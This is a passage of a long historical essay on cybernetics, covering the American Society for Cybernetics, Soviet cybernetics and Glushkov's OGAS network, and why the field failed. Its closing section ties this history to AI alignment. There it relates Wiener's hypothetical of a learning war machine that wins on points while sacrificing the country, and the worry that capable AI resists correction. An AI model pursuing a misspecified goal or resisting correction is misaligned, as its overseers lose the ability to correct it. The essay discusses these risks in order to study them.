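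Dubberly and Pangaro describe links between second-order cybernetics, design and the American counterculture. Bateson introduced von Foerster to Stewart Brand, publisher of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, and Brand's foundation used money from the catalogue to publish *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*. They also connect Pask's work on conversation with Ted Nelson's on hypertext, and conclude that designers are responsible for what they design. Pangaro later became president of the American Society for Cybernetics, so this is an insider's account.

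### The Society after 1974

The Society was in poor shape when von Foerster gave his talk. It held no meetings in the late 1970s, and a conflict among its officers in Washington led to a rival American Cybernetics Association in Philadelphia. The two reunited a few years later under the Society's name, using the Association's by-laws.

Von Foerster's former colleagues and students kept in touch through an early email network, which Umpleby ran for three years with a National Science Foundation grant. When the grant ran out, universities would not pay the telephone charges. Umpleby's work on the network led to his election as president of the Society, which began holding conferences again. In the late 1980s its members taught tutorials on first- and second-order cybernetics before systems conferences, hoping to start a scientific revolution.

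At a 1987 conference in St. Gallen, Switzerland, the Society's members decided to concentrate almost exclusively on second-order cybernetics. Umpleby writes that this reduced the membership to about one hundred, but he gives no yearly figures to show how quickly people left. The decision cannot explain the field's earlier troubles, since the Society was already small and had lost control of its journal more than ten years before.

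Mead had asked the members, among other things, which groups they wanted, and they had answered by narrowing the field. They took up the rest of her proposal much later. As president from 2009 to 2014, Ranulph Glanville organised conferences as conversations whose programmes could change along the way, and revised the by-laws in the same spirit. Pangaro, who became president in 2021, turned to practical problems outside the Society. Pickering told his British audience in 2025 that he was no longer sure a revival could centre on cybernetics as it now exists, and suggested calling it something else.

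## What happened in the Soviet Union, where the state adopted cybernetics?

In the early 1950s, Soviet newspapers called cybernetics a fraud. By the late 1960s, the Soviet Academy of Sciences had made it one of its four divisions. By comparison, the American Society for Cybernetics had about a hundred members in the late 1980s. The main histories of the Soviet reversal are by Slava Gerovitch, a historian of science at MIT, and Benjamin Peters, who studies the history of media.

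### The press campaign

In January 1950 Time magazine put an early computer on its cover and asked whether man could build a superman. According to Gerovitch's *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union*, Soviet journalists were looking for material to fill their quota of anti-American propaganda. That year the journalist Boris Agapov mocked the American excitement about thinking machines and described Wiener as known only for being old, fleshy and a cigar smoker. Soviet research libraries then took *Cybernetics* off their open shelves.

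Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, lists the attacks that followed. In 1952 a literary newspaper called cybernetics a "science" of obscurantists. In 1953 someone using the name "Materialist" wrote in the journal *Questions of Philosophy* that cybernetics served capitalists. The 1954 edition of a standard philosophical dictionary called it a "reactionary pseudoscience" that aimed to turn workers into extensions of machines. Gerovitch points out in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009) that the critics contradicted themselves by also saying that cybernetics helped the Americans build automated weapons.

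Peters finds no direct evidence that Stalin took part in the Soviet attacks on cybernetics. Soviet critics were also attacking relativity, genetics and structural linguistics in the same years, and one information theorist remembered them criticizing cybernetics with indifference and even fatigue. Peters concludes that they objected to its American origin and said little about its content. Its defenders therefore had few technical arguments to answer.

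### The 1955 defence

Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, found Wiener's book in the secret library of a military design bureau, where he had gone to study uses for computers. He took it to his former teacher, the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov, who encouraged him to write an article and suggested adding Sergei Sobolev as a co-author. Sobolev had worked on the Soviet atomic bomb and was hard to accuse of disloyalty. Nobody knows how much of the article Sobolev wrote.

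In 1952 Kitov and Lyapunov offered an article defending cybernetics to *Questions of Philosophy*, which was still printing attacks on the field. The editors agreed to publish it if the Communist Party gave permission. Party officials said that the attitude to cybernetics had to change, but gradually, and advised the two men to give public lectures first. Stalin died in March 1953. Kitov and Lyapunov lectured for two years, and the article appeared in 1955.

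Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov divided cybernetics into information theory, the theory of electronic computers and the theory of automatic control (English translation in Flores, 2022, *Soviet Cybernetics*). They admitted that it was not yet "a sufficiently coherent and operational scientific discipline", but thought that a single measure of information could connect the sciences, as the concept of energy had. They also noted that a very small signal can direct a great deal of energy, as when a telephone call stops a factory.

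Much of the article responds to likely political objections. It compares computers to excavators, which help human hands without replacing them. It also defends Wiener against the charge that he wanted to apply cybernetics to the history of society, correctly reporting his doubts about doing so. It ends by suggesting that reactionaries abroad may have spread an idealistic version of cybernetics to mislead and delay Soviet scientists, which implied that those who had attacked cybernetics were helping the enemy. Six years later, the Party proposed applying cybernetics to the whole economy.

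The same issue carried a second defence, by Ernest Kolman, a philosopher who had long denounced mathematicians for ideological errors. In a 1954 lecture, he had argued that the Americans were unlikely to pay for cybernetics institutes and congresses just to discredit Soviet psychology when cheaper propaganda was available.

### Why scientists wanted the word

Peters observes that the 1955 article put the computer where Wiener had put the servomechanism. Anyone who programmed a computer could therefore claim to be working in cybernetics, including people whose subjects had been in trouble under Stalin. Gerovitch gives these examples in his Baltic Worlds essay:

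| Suppressed subject | New name | Orthodoxy it opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Genetics | Biological cybernetics | Trofim Lysenko's biology, which rejected classical genetics |
| Physiology outside Pavlov's school | Physiological cybernetics | The school of Ivan Pavlov |
| Structural linguistics | Cybernetic linguistics | Historical and comparative language study |

Mathematical economics similarly became "economic cybernetics". The new vocabulary gave some protection because it sounded exact and neutral. Gerovitch, in *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War*, describes how some Soviet scientists defended their work by translating it into the language of Marxism, while others insisted that its content had nothing to do with ideology. The 1955 article combined both defenses, with pages of formulas followed by a call to expose the capitalists.

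Officials liked the word for different reasons. Peters thinks cybernetics offered them the prospect of controlling information throughout society without Stalin's violence. Reformers and censors could both support it as long as they didn't have to define it precisely.

### Berg's council and the Party programme

In 1959 the Academy of Sciences set up a Council on Cybernetics under Aksel Berg, an engineer and admiral. It began with eight sections, covering mathematics, engineering, economics, computing machines, biology, linguistics, reliability theory and military matters. In October 1961 the council published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, in time for the Party's Twenty-Second Congress. The programme the Party adopted there promised wide use of cybernetics, computers and control systems in industry, transport, research, planning and accounting. Newspapers began to call computers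 "machines of communism". About a thousand specialists attended a Moscow conference on the philosophy of cybernetics in June 1962. By 1967 the council had added sections for chemistry, psychology, transport and justice.

Leading Soviet cyberneticists did not agree on what cybernetics was. In 1958 Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov listed four definitions: the study of control systems; Wiener's study of control in machines, organisms and societies; the study of how information is sent, processed and stored, which the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov preferred; and Lyapunov's study of the structure of algorithms. The definitions covered different things. A library catalogue, for example, stores information but controls nothing, so it belongs to cybernetics under Kolmogorov's definition but not under the first.

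In 1964 the information theorist Igor Poletaev complained that loose usage was turning cybernetics into a "science of sciences" with no subject matter of its own. The biologist Nikolai Timofeef-Ressovsky joked about the same problem when he put a letter in the wrong envelope and told Lyapunov that it was "a complete cybernetics".

Soviet cybernetics therefore succeeded as an institution where the American field had failed. It had money, posts, publications and the Party's approval, but its unity was largely administrative. It still lacked an agreed set of problems and a method that a linguist and a transport engineer could both learn. I think the patronage made this worse, because each subject that joined for protection brought its own problems, and the council had good reason to admit them all. Once geneticists could safely call their work genetics again, they had less need to call it cybernetics.

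Peters writes that by the 1970s little more than the name and a shared interest in computer modelling held the subfields together. In the 1980s "informatics" replaced "cybernetics" as the name. He declines to call this a failure, because nobody can know how Soviet science would have developed without cybernetics. That is fair, but the case does show that a field can receive institutes and prestige from the state for a decade and still lack a common theory.

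### Glushkov's network

The largest plan to come out of economic cybernetics was a national computer network. Kitov was the first to propose one, in letters to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in January and autumn 1959. The same computers were to run the economy in peacetime and serve the army in war. According to a short biography of Kitov by Yury Revich, which Flores also publishes, the second letter came with a 200-page draft and began by criticising the Defence Ministry. The Party leadership sent it to the ministry for review. Kitov lost his Party membership and his post as head of the military computing centre he had founded.

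In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, proposed a civilian network that became known as OGAS, from the Russian for "all-state automated system". P2P Foundation's *OGAS*, a wiki page, describes three layers connected by telephone lines: one centre in Moscow, several hundred regional centres, and up to 20,000 local centres in factories and elsewhere. With 400 regional centres, for example, each would serve about 50 local ones, and Moscow would exchange data with 400 centres instead of 20,000.

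Economic cyberneticians described planning as one large feedback system. Suppose a steel mill produces 10 per cent less than its plan in March. If planners learn of this at the end of the year, the tractor factory that needed the steel has already missed its own target. With the OGAS network, the regional centre could see the shortfall within days and look for steel nearby, and Moscow would have to act only if the region had none. OGAS would have kept state plans and not introduced market prices. It was meant to let planners make corrections sooner, which matters because late corrections can make a feedback system unstable. Chile's Project Cybersyn had a similar aim on a much smaller scale.

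Glushkov asked for at least 100 billion rubles, about $850 billion in 2016 money according to the P2P Foundation wiki, and expected the network to save five times the investment in its first fifteen years. Revich reports that Glushkov warned it would take three or four five-year plans to build and cost more than the nuclear and space programmes combined. The wiki says it would have taken thirty years to complete. I would treat the savings forecast as a guess, since nobody had run even one region this way.

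On 1 October 1970 Glushkov presented the plan to the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee. According to the New East Digital Archive, he had been promised the support of Leonid Brezhnev, the Party leader, and Aleksei Kosygin, the premier. The Politburo refused to fund the plan. It came under the Central Statistical Administration, and the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, saw it as a threat to his ministry. In 1971 the next Party congress approved only more local management systems, so factories had computers but no network connecting them. A later plan by Glushkov was also underfunded.

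### Where Gerovitch and Peters differ

Peters (2016) says that his book *How Not to Network a Nation* grew out of a draft of Gerovitch's article *InterNyet* (2008), so the two works naturally share much of the story. Peters and Gerovitch both blame the Soviet bureaucracy but describe its behaviour differently.

Gerovitch argues that computers threatened the power of officials at every level. Government agencies kept reviewing, revising and reorganising the economic reform until it stopped, which left the network without a purpose. Peters emphasises unregulated competition among self-interested institutions. He contrasts this with ARPANET, the American military research network that went online in 1969, which had steady state subsidies and researchers who worked together.

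If Gerovitch is right, officials would have resisted the network whoever ran it, but if rivalry was the main trouble, the Ministry of Finance might have accepted a network of its own. Garbuzov's objection fits Peters's explanation, as does an exchange from the mid-1960s that Gerovitch himself reports. Economists asked the Defence Ministry to share the network it was building, and the ministry replied that it got all the money it asked for while they got none, and that "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money." But a declassified report on Soviet management systems supports Gerovitch. In it, the CIA wrote that tight integration leaves managers "little room for error or obfuscation". Both motives were probably at work, and I can't see how the evidence here would separate them.

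A shortage of computers would have caused trouble even without the quarrels. The Central Economic Mathematical Institute, founded in Moscow in 1963 to design the economic system, got its first computer in 1967 and had to install it in a local high school. The institute's first "network" consisted of two machines. In 1970 the Soviet Union was buying computers from the British firm ICL, according to *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Volume 4, No. 9* (Holland, 1970), a report for the American research organisation RAND. I therefore find Gerovitch's comparison with ARPANET more useful than Peters's. Gerovitch notes that ARPANET's builders wanted only to let research groups share computers, whereas the Soviet planners wanted to reform an entire economy.

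The two historians also explain the decline of Soviet cybernetics differently. Gerovitch argues in *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* that the reformers' precise language eventually blended with the official jargon it had challenged. Peters sees a pattern common in Russian technology, in which early invention gives way to stagnation.

### The "cybernetics gap"

The CIA mistakenly treated Soviet enthusiasm for cybernetics as government policy. On 15 October 1962, John Ford, who led the agency's group on the subject, was at the defence secretary's house warning Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other officials about Soviet cybernetics when news arrived of Soviet missiles in Cuba.

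Peters writes that the missile crisis unexpectedly defused the alarm, but the letters Gerovitch cites suggest otherwise. Five days later, during the crisis, the president's assistant Arthur Schlesinger wrote to Robert Kennedy that if America went on neglecting cybernetics, "we are finished". In November President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to set up a panel on the subject, which met several times in 1963.

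The panel was not impressed. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that Soviet mathematical planning was only the operations research American companies already did. Herbert Simon, another member, later called the CIA's document "a fairy story" and joked that a more frightening report would have brought American AI all the money it could use. When Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964, the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant.

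Talk of a gap nevertheless helped create the American Society for Cybernetics. Umpleby says the society owed less to the Macy conferences than to the Cold War. The luncheon club that founded it in 1964 included Ford, men from IBM and the computer maker Univac, and an official of the Atomic Energy Commission. None of the founders Umpleby names had been a core member of the Macy group. That November, at a conference at Georgetown University, Ford predicted that governments would compete over new information techniques for the next fifteen years. He later became the society's president.

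Gerovitch thinks the scare also harmed American cybernetics by associating it with communism and making federal money harder to get. He quotes von Foerster's recollection that officials "wanted to chase out cybernetics as fast as they could". But von Foerster's own laboratory gained military grants in the four years after 1964, so the timing does not fit well.

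## Which explanation of the failure fits the evidence?

In the talk that von Foerster titled "Cybernetics of Cybernetics", Margaret Mead said that the Macy group had wanted a language abstract enough to cross disciplines, and had expected to do joint research in it. "Instead, the whole thing fragmented," she said, in a passage Umpleby quotes. By her account, Wiener's book fascinated intellectuals, and for a while it looked as if his ideas would become a way of thought, but they didn't.

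Mead described an outcome but did not say what caused it. Umpleby doubts her description, because people had stayed in their home disciplines and the movement may never have come together. Other writers have blamed the universities, the sponsors, the publicity, a contradiction in the theory, and the success of the field's ideas elsewhere.

### When did cybernetics fail?

Historians disagree about when cybernetics failed, and the date matters because a cause has to come before its effect. Malapi-Nelson considers cybernetics dead by 1954, a year after the last Macy conference. Bowker (1993), in *How to Be Universal*, writes that it expanded exponentially between 1943 and 1970. Kline thinks it began to fade towards the end of the 1960s, according to *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, David Auerbach's review of his book in Issues in Science and Technology.

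These writers are dating different things. Malapi-Nelson means the original circle around Wiener, McCulloch and von Neumann, and he treats the Illinois laboratory as a different project under the same name. Bowker means the wider movement. Wiener's quarrel with McCulloch in the early 1950s can help explain the end of the circle. Oliver Selfridge, one of its youngest members, thought losing contact with Wiener did enormous damage. But the quarrel did not stop the movement from growing, since the Illinois laboratory, the American Society for Cybernetics and the Soviet council all came later.

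Dates also weaken the popular explanation that Minsky and Papert's 1969 book on perceptrons turned sponsors against neural networks, and that cybernetics lost its funding along with them. Malapi-Nelson replies that cybernetics was already dead by 1969, but this is true only of the original circle. His stronger argument is that neural networks were just one part of cybernetics. Wiener's theory of feedback did not depend on them.

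### Disagreement, departments and money

Umpleby explains why cyberneticians never agreed on fundamentals by citing Eric Dent, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on the subject at George Washington University. Dent argues that the systems sciences expanded ordinary science in eight directions after the war: causality, determinism, relationships, holism, environment, self-organisation, reflexivity and observation. Each field emphasised its own combination of the eight, out of 255 possible. A control engineer might focus on circular causality and the environment, and a second-order therapist on reflexivity and observation, so they work on different questions and develop different methods.

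Umpleby's own comparison of three periods shows the same thing. Engineers wanted theories that explain what they observe, biologists of the mind wanted to include the observer in science, and social cyberneticians wanted to explain how the natural and social sciences are related. Solving one of these problems would not have helped much with the other two.

This is good evidence that the disagreement existed, but not that it caused the failure. Students who take courses with the same textbooks and exams come to regard the same problems as important. Cybernetics had few such courses, so its disunity may have resulted partly from having no departments.

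Umpleby blames the universities for the lack of departments. He writes that established disciplines often feel threatened by fields that cross their boundaries. He thinks people keep reinventing the ideas because there are so few programmes. He gives the example of complex systems researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, who rarely refer to earlier work in cybernetics.

Universities did accept some new subjects in those years. Imperial College, for example, set up a department of computing and control. Employers needed its graduates, who could write programs or design control systems. It is harder to say who would have hired a general cybernetician. The lack of departments explains why the field did not outlast its founders, but it does not explain why nobody built those departments.

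The evidence that lost funding contributed to the failure is clearest at Illinois, where the laboratory closed soon after its grants ran out. That explains when the laboratory closed, but not why the American field depended so heavily on that laboratory. Auerbach reports that Kline also points to the deaths of the field's leaders and a less sympathetic younger generation. But every field loses its founders, so their deaths help explain the failure only if they left few successors.

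### Universal claims and popular excitement

According to Bowker, cyberneticians differed from traditional scientists in claiming, to varying degrees, that they were producing a universal science. He studied the rhetoric they used to support this claim, and describes cybernetics as a "distributed passage point". The term complements "obligatory passage point", which sociologists of science use for something that other people have to go through to get what they want. Bowker's term suggests a vocabulary that was available in many fields at once, and such a vocabulary can spread quickly without its users having to join anything.

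Bowker's article covers years of growth, and its abstract does not attribute a decline to the rhetoric. The statistician Cosma Shalizi suggests why the vocabulary might have run out of uses in *Cybernetics*, an online notebook entry begun in the 1990s and last updated in January 2026. He argues that control and communication work differently in detail in animals and machines, and that neither resembles how they work in society. The similarities, he says, are very general, such as the need for feedback and for a channel to carry information, and specialists already know about them.

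In the History of Anthropology Review, the anthropologist Samuel Collins quotes a complaint by Mead and Bateson that shows how a word's meaning could change. They said the psychologist Kurt Lewin took "feedback" to mean going back to a group and telling its members what had happened. By that definition, a teacher who reads out last term's marks has given feedback even if nobody changes anything. Wiener and Rosenblueth could use the engineers' definition to calculate the frequency of a muscle's contractions, but Lewin's definition doesn't allow any such calculation.

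Kline also emphasises popular excitement. According to Auerbach, Kline describes cybernetics as many things, including a buzzword and a fad. According to the British Society for Literature and Science review of the book, Kline thinks the word had been reduced by the 1980s to the "all-purpose adjective" cyber. Malapi-Nelson notes that Wiener had tried from the beginning to calm the excitement.

The excitement about cybernetics may have attracted people who left when the fashion changed. But information theory was fashionable too, and it lasted, which suggests a problem with this explanation. A review in Technology and Society lists chapters in Kline's book titled "The Cybernetics Craze" and "The Information Bandwagon".

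### Machines that could not be built

Malapi-Nelson thinks these explanations overlook a contradiction in the theory. In his account, cyberneticians defined a machine by what it does, whatever it is made of. They also thought the way to understand something was to build a machine that behaves like it. He argues that Ashby and von Neumann both found they could not follow this method when the thing they were studying became complicated.

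Ashby accepted that the homeostat had too few variables to resemble a living thing, and he had already built a larger machine called DAMS. He watched DAMS for two years without seeing it settle into any orderly pattern, then abandoned it and turned to the abstract study of systems.

Von Neumann had turned from the brain to simpler things that reproduce, and he designed a machine that would build copies of itself out of parts. The design raised practical problems, such as how the machine would solder the parts together and get energy. He moved the problem to a two-dimensional grid, where a pattern can copy itself without solder or fuel, but died before finishing the work.

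Malapi-Nelson argues that Ashby and von Neumann gave up what had made cybernetics distinctive when they stopped building machines. But their abstract work was productive. Ashby's best-known result, the law of requisite variety, is a theorem about tables. Von Neumann's grid was an early cellular automaton, a kind of model that Umpleby lists among the sources of the Santa Fe Institute's methods. Other cyberneticians kept building things, such as Pask's artworks and Beer's pond experiment. Malapi-Nelson found a real difficulty in two research programmes, but it's not clear why it should have ended the whole field.

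### Absorption into other fields

Shalizi describes cybernetics as "a science which seems to have dissolved into the others". He credits it with helping to start fields such as cognitive science and with spreading about a dozen ideas and pieces of applied mathematics. One of his examples is *Spikes*, a book about how nerve cells represent information. He thinks people would once have hailed it as a masterwork of biological cybernetics, but now see it as a good neuroscience book that uses some tools from information theory and engineering.

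In 2021 Shalizi added that his entry had been a little harsh, and that he had been too optimistic in assuming that everyone who needed an idea such as a working feedback channel had already taken it up. Umpleby's complaint about the Santa Fe Institute also suggests that other fields had not fully absorbed cybernetics, since researchers had to rediscover some of its ideas.

Umpleby's list of four traditions fits Shalizi's account well. Turing's and von Neumann's work became computer science, AI and robotics, and Wiener's became part of electrical engineering. These fields had definite problems, such as making a program play checkers or keeping a missile on course. McCulloch's tradition became second-order cybernetics, and Bateson and Mead's continued in the social sciences. The American Society for Cybernetics kept both. Collins writes that cybernetics in anthropology had "fizzled out by the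 1970s".

The absorption of cybernetic ideas into other fields does not by itself explain why so little remained of cybernetics as a separate field. A field can keep its own departments after others adopt its ideas. Biologists, economists and doctors all use statistics, and universities still train statisticians, because the people who use the methods need specialists to extend and teach them.

### Comparing the branches

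The table compares five branches, or close relatives, of cybernetics.

| Branch | Money | Method newcomers could learn | Customers with definite problems | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernetics at Illinois | Military grants until the early 1970s | No set curriculum | Few | The laboratory closed in the mid-1970s |
| Soviet cybernetics | State support | Only within each subject | Planners, who got much less than the plans promised | "Informatics" replaced the name in the 1980s |
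| Information theory | Telephone industry | Yes, with theorems | Yes | It became part of engineering and computer science |
| Control engineering | Industry and the military | Yes, with theorems | Yes | It became a lasting discipline |
| Symbolic AI | Large, steady military grants | Yes, through programming | Few at first | It became a lasting field |

The Soviet case weakens the claim that cybernetics failed mainly because it lost funding. Soviet cyberneticians had institutes, posts and the approval of the Communist Party, but still did not develop a common method. American AI researchers also depended on government money, but their students could learn to program and then improve on one another's programs. Money seems to have helped a field last if its members had something shared to teach.

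Auerbach thinks information theory outlasted cybernetics because Shannon kept it a technical framework and left aside questions about meaning and minds. He also says that the legacy of cybernetics "is not tied to any particular set of equations". That overlooks the Wiener filter, which also lasted, though engineers could use it without becoming cyberneticians. A theorem can therefore keep an idea in use without creating a separate discipline, and information theory itself survives mostly inside other departments.

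Control engineering split into specialities whose members complained about one another's jargon, but it kept its departments, so disagreement alone is not enough to destroy a field. Disagreement probably did more harm in cybernetics because cyberneticians had no departments to hold them together, and because referees from other subjects judged their proposals by different standards.

Popular excitement does not explain why some branches lasted and others did not. Journalists were excited about thinking machines in general, and McCarthy chose an ambitious name for AI.

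Absorption into other fields, a lack of departments and internal disagreement are compatible explanations, and together they fit the evidence best. When cyberneticians had a method that solved a practical problem, the work moved to a field that could train and employ people to do it. Those who still called their work cybernetics had less in common and fewer jobs to offer students, which made it harder to agree or to replace the founders. The main American laboratory then closed because it lost its grants.

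The table has only five cases, and control engineering had every advantage listed, so the comparison can't show which advantage mattered most. It would help to have counts over time, such as numbers of publications, degree programmes, or graduates in different jobs. Umpleby's membership figures for the American Society for Cybernetics are too rough for this, and they leave out engineers who belonged to other societies. Nobody can test what would have happened if Wiener had run an institute at MIT, or if ARPA had funded cybernetics as it funded AI.

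### A different kind of science?

Pickering agrees that cybernetics has become "a backwater", but he does not think this shows its ideas were wrong. In his 2025 talk, he contrasts cybernetics with physics, which he takes to be about a world we can know. He thinks Ashby, Walter, Beer, Pask and Bateson saw the world as ultimately unknowable and always able to surprise us. For him, the practical question is then how to get along with such a world, and his model for this is the homeostat, which works by trial and error.

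Beer, who worked on management, thought that the world was changing faster after the war, so organisations needed above all to adapt. In *Science of the Unknowable*, Pickering contrasts this view with mainstream informatics, which he thinks rests on a different picture of the world. A manager who expects surprises will care less about an exact forecast and more about how quickly the factory can respond.

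On this view, it is unfair to judge cybernetics by whether it produced a settled theory. Pickering thinks the problem lies in its social arrangements. He calls "regularising the social basis" the great unsolved problem of cybernetics and asks for new academic units, and even new universities. He says his own small attempts worked well but did not last.

Pickering is right that unpopularity does not refute an idea, though it does not support one either. His account covers only part of the field. He admits that no cybernetician explicitly wrote the story he tells, and that he got "no joy" from Wiener, whose predictor depended on finding stable statistics. He also thinks cybernetics has no more of an essence than physics does. Physics still has many departments, which is further evidence that disunity was not enough to cause the failure.

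His view is hard to test because he does not say what result would count against it. One could test a narrower version by comparing organisations that follow Beer's model with similar ones that do not, to see which recover faster from a shock.

### What still uses the name in 2026

Pickering names three homes for cybernetics today: the Cybernetics Society in Britain, the American Society for Cybernetics, and Metaphorum, a group that continues Beer's work. He says their main subjects are Beer's Viable System Model and second-order cybernetics. At the American society, Pangaro runs #NewMacy, a project modelled on the original Macy conferences. The British society held its 2025 conference at Loughborough University. Its Badlands series began with an event on how cybernetics could help police the internet, from which Pickering concluded that, by Ashby's law, the bad actors will always have more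 variety than the police. The engineers' Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society also keeps the word in its name.

The Australian National University has a School of Cybernetics. *The new cybernetics*, published by the school, describes the school's subject as "cyber-physical systems", such as drones and autonomous vehicles, which sense their surroundings, draw inferences and act on them. Its researchers study the people and environments around these systems as well as the machines, and they look back as far as the ancient stone fish traps at Brewarrina in Australia. The school lists a Master of Applied Cybernetics among its former students' degrees, so it has the kind of training programme that the Illinois laboratory lacked.

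ANU's *VC's staff update* on a reorganisation proposed removing "Cybernetics" from the name of the College of Engineering, Computing and Cybernetics, which would become the College of Systems and Society.

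## What does this history suggest for agent theory in AI alignment?

In a lecture printed in *Science* in May 1960, Wiener warned that people might give a machine the wrong purpose and find out too late. AI alignment, the effort to make advanced AI systems pursue what people actually want, starts from the same worry. Agent foundations is the part of alignment research closest to cybernetics, because its researchers are also looking for a general theory of purposeful systems.

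### Wiener's warning

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief that nothing comes out of a machine unless somebody has put it in, and that its owners can therefore always step in and change what it does. His example was IBM's checkers-playing machine, which rated each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as the pieces gained and their freedom to move. It also studied records of past games and changed the weights to suit the games that ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer using weights that nobody had chosen.

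Wiener's main argument was that machines may act faster than people can understand what they are doing, even if people can in principle understand anything a machine does. People control things by feedback, so an off switch is useless to someone who doesn't know when to press it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which patients have working muscles but cannot stand because they get no signals about the position of their limbs. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months late that he should have stopped production.

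A learning machine for nuclear war would have to learn from war games, because nobody could train it on real wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country.

Wiener concluded that if people use a machine too fast for them to interfere with, they had better be sure its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". People can therefore either get the purpose right or keep the ability to interfere, and alignment researchers pursue both. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers work on specifying human values and work on corrigibility, which means making a system accept correction. Wiener doubted that the ability to interfere could last. He compared machines to slaves, whose owners wanted them to be both clever and obedient, and wrote that "complete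 subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". The review lists a similar difficulty, "Corrigibility is anti-natural", among the field's standard problems.

Wiener had been calmer a few years earlier. In a 1952 paper, he expected computers to stay far simpler than brains. Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, commented on that paper in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981). He wrote that Wiener went on to develop "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that Wiener's fears proved largely unjustified. Samuel was right that computers had done a great deal of good by 1981. But people could still interrupt and correct those computers, so their record was a poor test of a warning about machines that people cannot interrupt.

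A post on LessWrong, the online forum where much agent foundations work appears, notes a "strong overlap" between Wiener's article and the forum's discussions of AI risk (*Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*). This overlap is not evidence that the forum's ideas came from Wiener. Its early members came mainly from transhumanist mailing lists and economics blogs, and they seem to have come to worry about AI largely on their own.

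### What agent foundations asks

Agent foundations researchers try to precisely define ideas such as agency, optimisation and decision, hoping this will help people align AI systems far more capable than humans. One basic question is what makes something an agent at all, which is close to the question Taylor raised about the compass needle.

Another question is how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. A robot that can read its own program faces this problem, but a chess program doesn't, because it is not on the board. Suppose someone offers the robot either $5 or $10, and it decides by proving statements of the form "if I take this, I will get that much". If it first proves that it will take the $5, it can also prove "if I take the $10, I will get nothing", because in logic a false condition implies anything. The robot then compares $5 with nothing and takes the $5, which makes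 the original proof correct. Every step is valid, and a theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that such self-confirming proofs can exist.

Unlike von Foerster's account of the observer, the puzzle of the two bills is precise enough for someone to solve.

Researchers have solved some puzzles of this type. One involves the sentence S, "S has a probability below one half." A reasoner that knows exactly what probabilities it assigns cannot assign any to S. If it gives S less than one half, then S is true and it should give 1. If it gives one half or more, S is false and it should give 0. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano and colleagues let the reasoner know its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but never exactly. It can then give S a probability of one half, because it can't tell whether that probability is slightly below one half.

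Much of this work began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), earlier called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that people should understand agents mathematically before anyone built a very powerful one. People who followed the institute still disagree about whether it also planned, in the early 2010s, to build one itself with a small team.

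Few people work on agent theory. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists eight people under agent foundations. For three neighbouring lines of theory, it estimates 1 to 10, 1 to 10, and 3 full-time equivalent researchers, or 5 to 23 in total, and some people work on more than one. The review used only public information and, according to its *Methodology* page, will have missed people. It divides technical AI safety into about 70 research agendas and estimates that the field as a whole is growing by around 20 per cent a year.

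One of the groups is Dovetail, led by Alex Altair, a former MIRI fellow, and Alfred Harwood, who generalised Conant and Ashby's theorem about regulators. Some of its research builds directly on theorems in the cybernetic tradition. In a call for new fellows, Dovetail (2025) suggested extending one of Touchette and Lloyd's results on control to several time steps, or replacing entropy with utility. It also suggested finding more plausible goals for Richens and colleagues' theorem on world models. Cifuentes, a fellow that winter, extended that theorem, and *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* (2026) lists a talk on his extension.

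### Can anyone learn about agents without experiments?

Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes his work as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. He is trying to understand something real by proving theorems, and he has never felt he needed an experiment. The powerful agents he cares about do not exist yet, and he thinks building one to study it would be far too dangerous. He also thinks researchers already have the information they need, because they know the mathematics of computation and of learning algorithms but have yet to work out what follows from it.

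Altair's model is the theory of computation, which Alan Turing began in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. That order of events supports Altair, although he is wrong to say that Turing wanted to help people build better computers. Turing's paper answered a question in logic, and he started from a person calculating with pencil and paper. Cybernetics offers a less encouraging example in McCulloch and Pitts's theorem, which also required no experiment but did more for the design of computers than for the study of the brain.

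In a long reply to Altair's essay, a reader who does not work on AI safety questions the use of computation as a model for a theory of agents. The reader argues that computation turned out to have a simple definition but many other intuitive ideas have not, and that people remember the elegant theories that fitted the world and forget the many more that did not. The reader adds that we can already study two sorts of agent, human beings and current AI models, which anyone can test cheaply, and asks why anyone should trust a theory of agents about the first very powerful system if it explains nothing about either.

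Another reader answered that Galileo, Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard all reached basic concepts by reasoning, that people forget most experiments too, and that a few successes can outweigh many failures. The critic replied that these concepts lasted because scientists went on to test them. Altair's own examples support the critic. Cosmologists could observe the universe even though they could not create one. Nuclear physicists got the first reactor and bomb mostly right on the first attempt, as Altair says, but only after measuring how neutrons behave in uranium.

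Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and now works on agent foundations, offered a different defence in 2026, arguing that science advances furthest when new concepts reorganise a subject, and that agent foundations is the only branch of alignment research that consistently looks for them. Motion and life also seemed too messy for a simple theory before Newton and Darwin, so he does not consider the apparent messiness of intelligence strong evidence against one. He acknowledges that he is defending his own field, but he also dismissed it for his first five years in AI safety.

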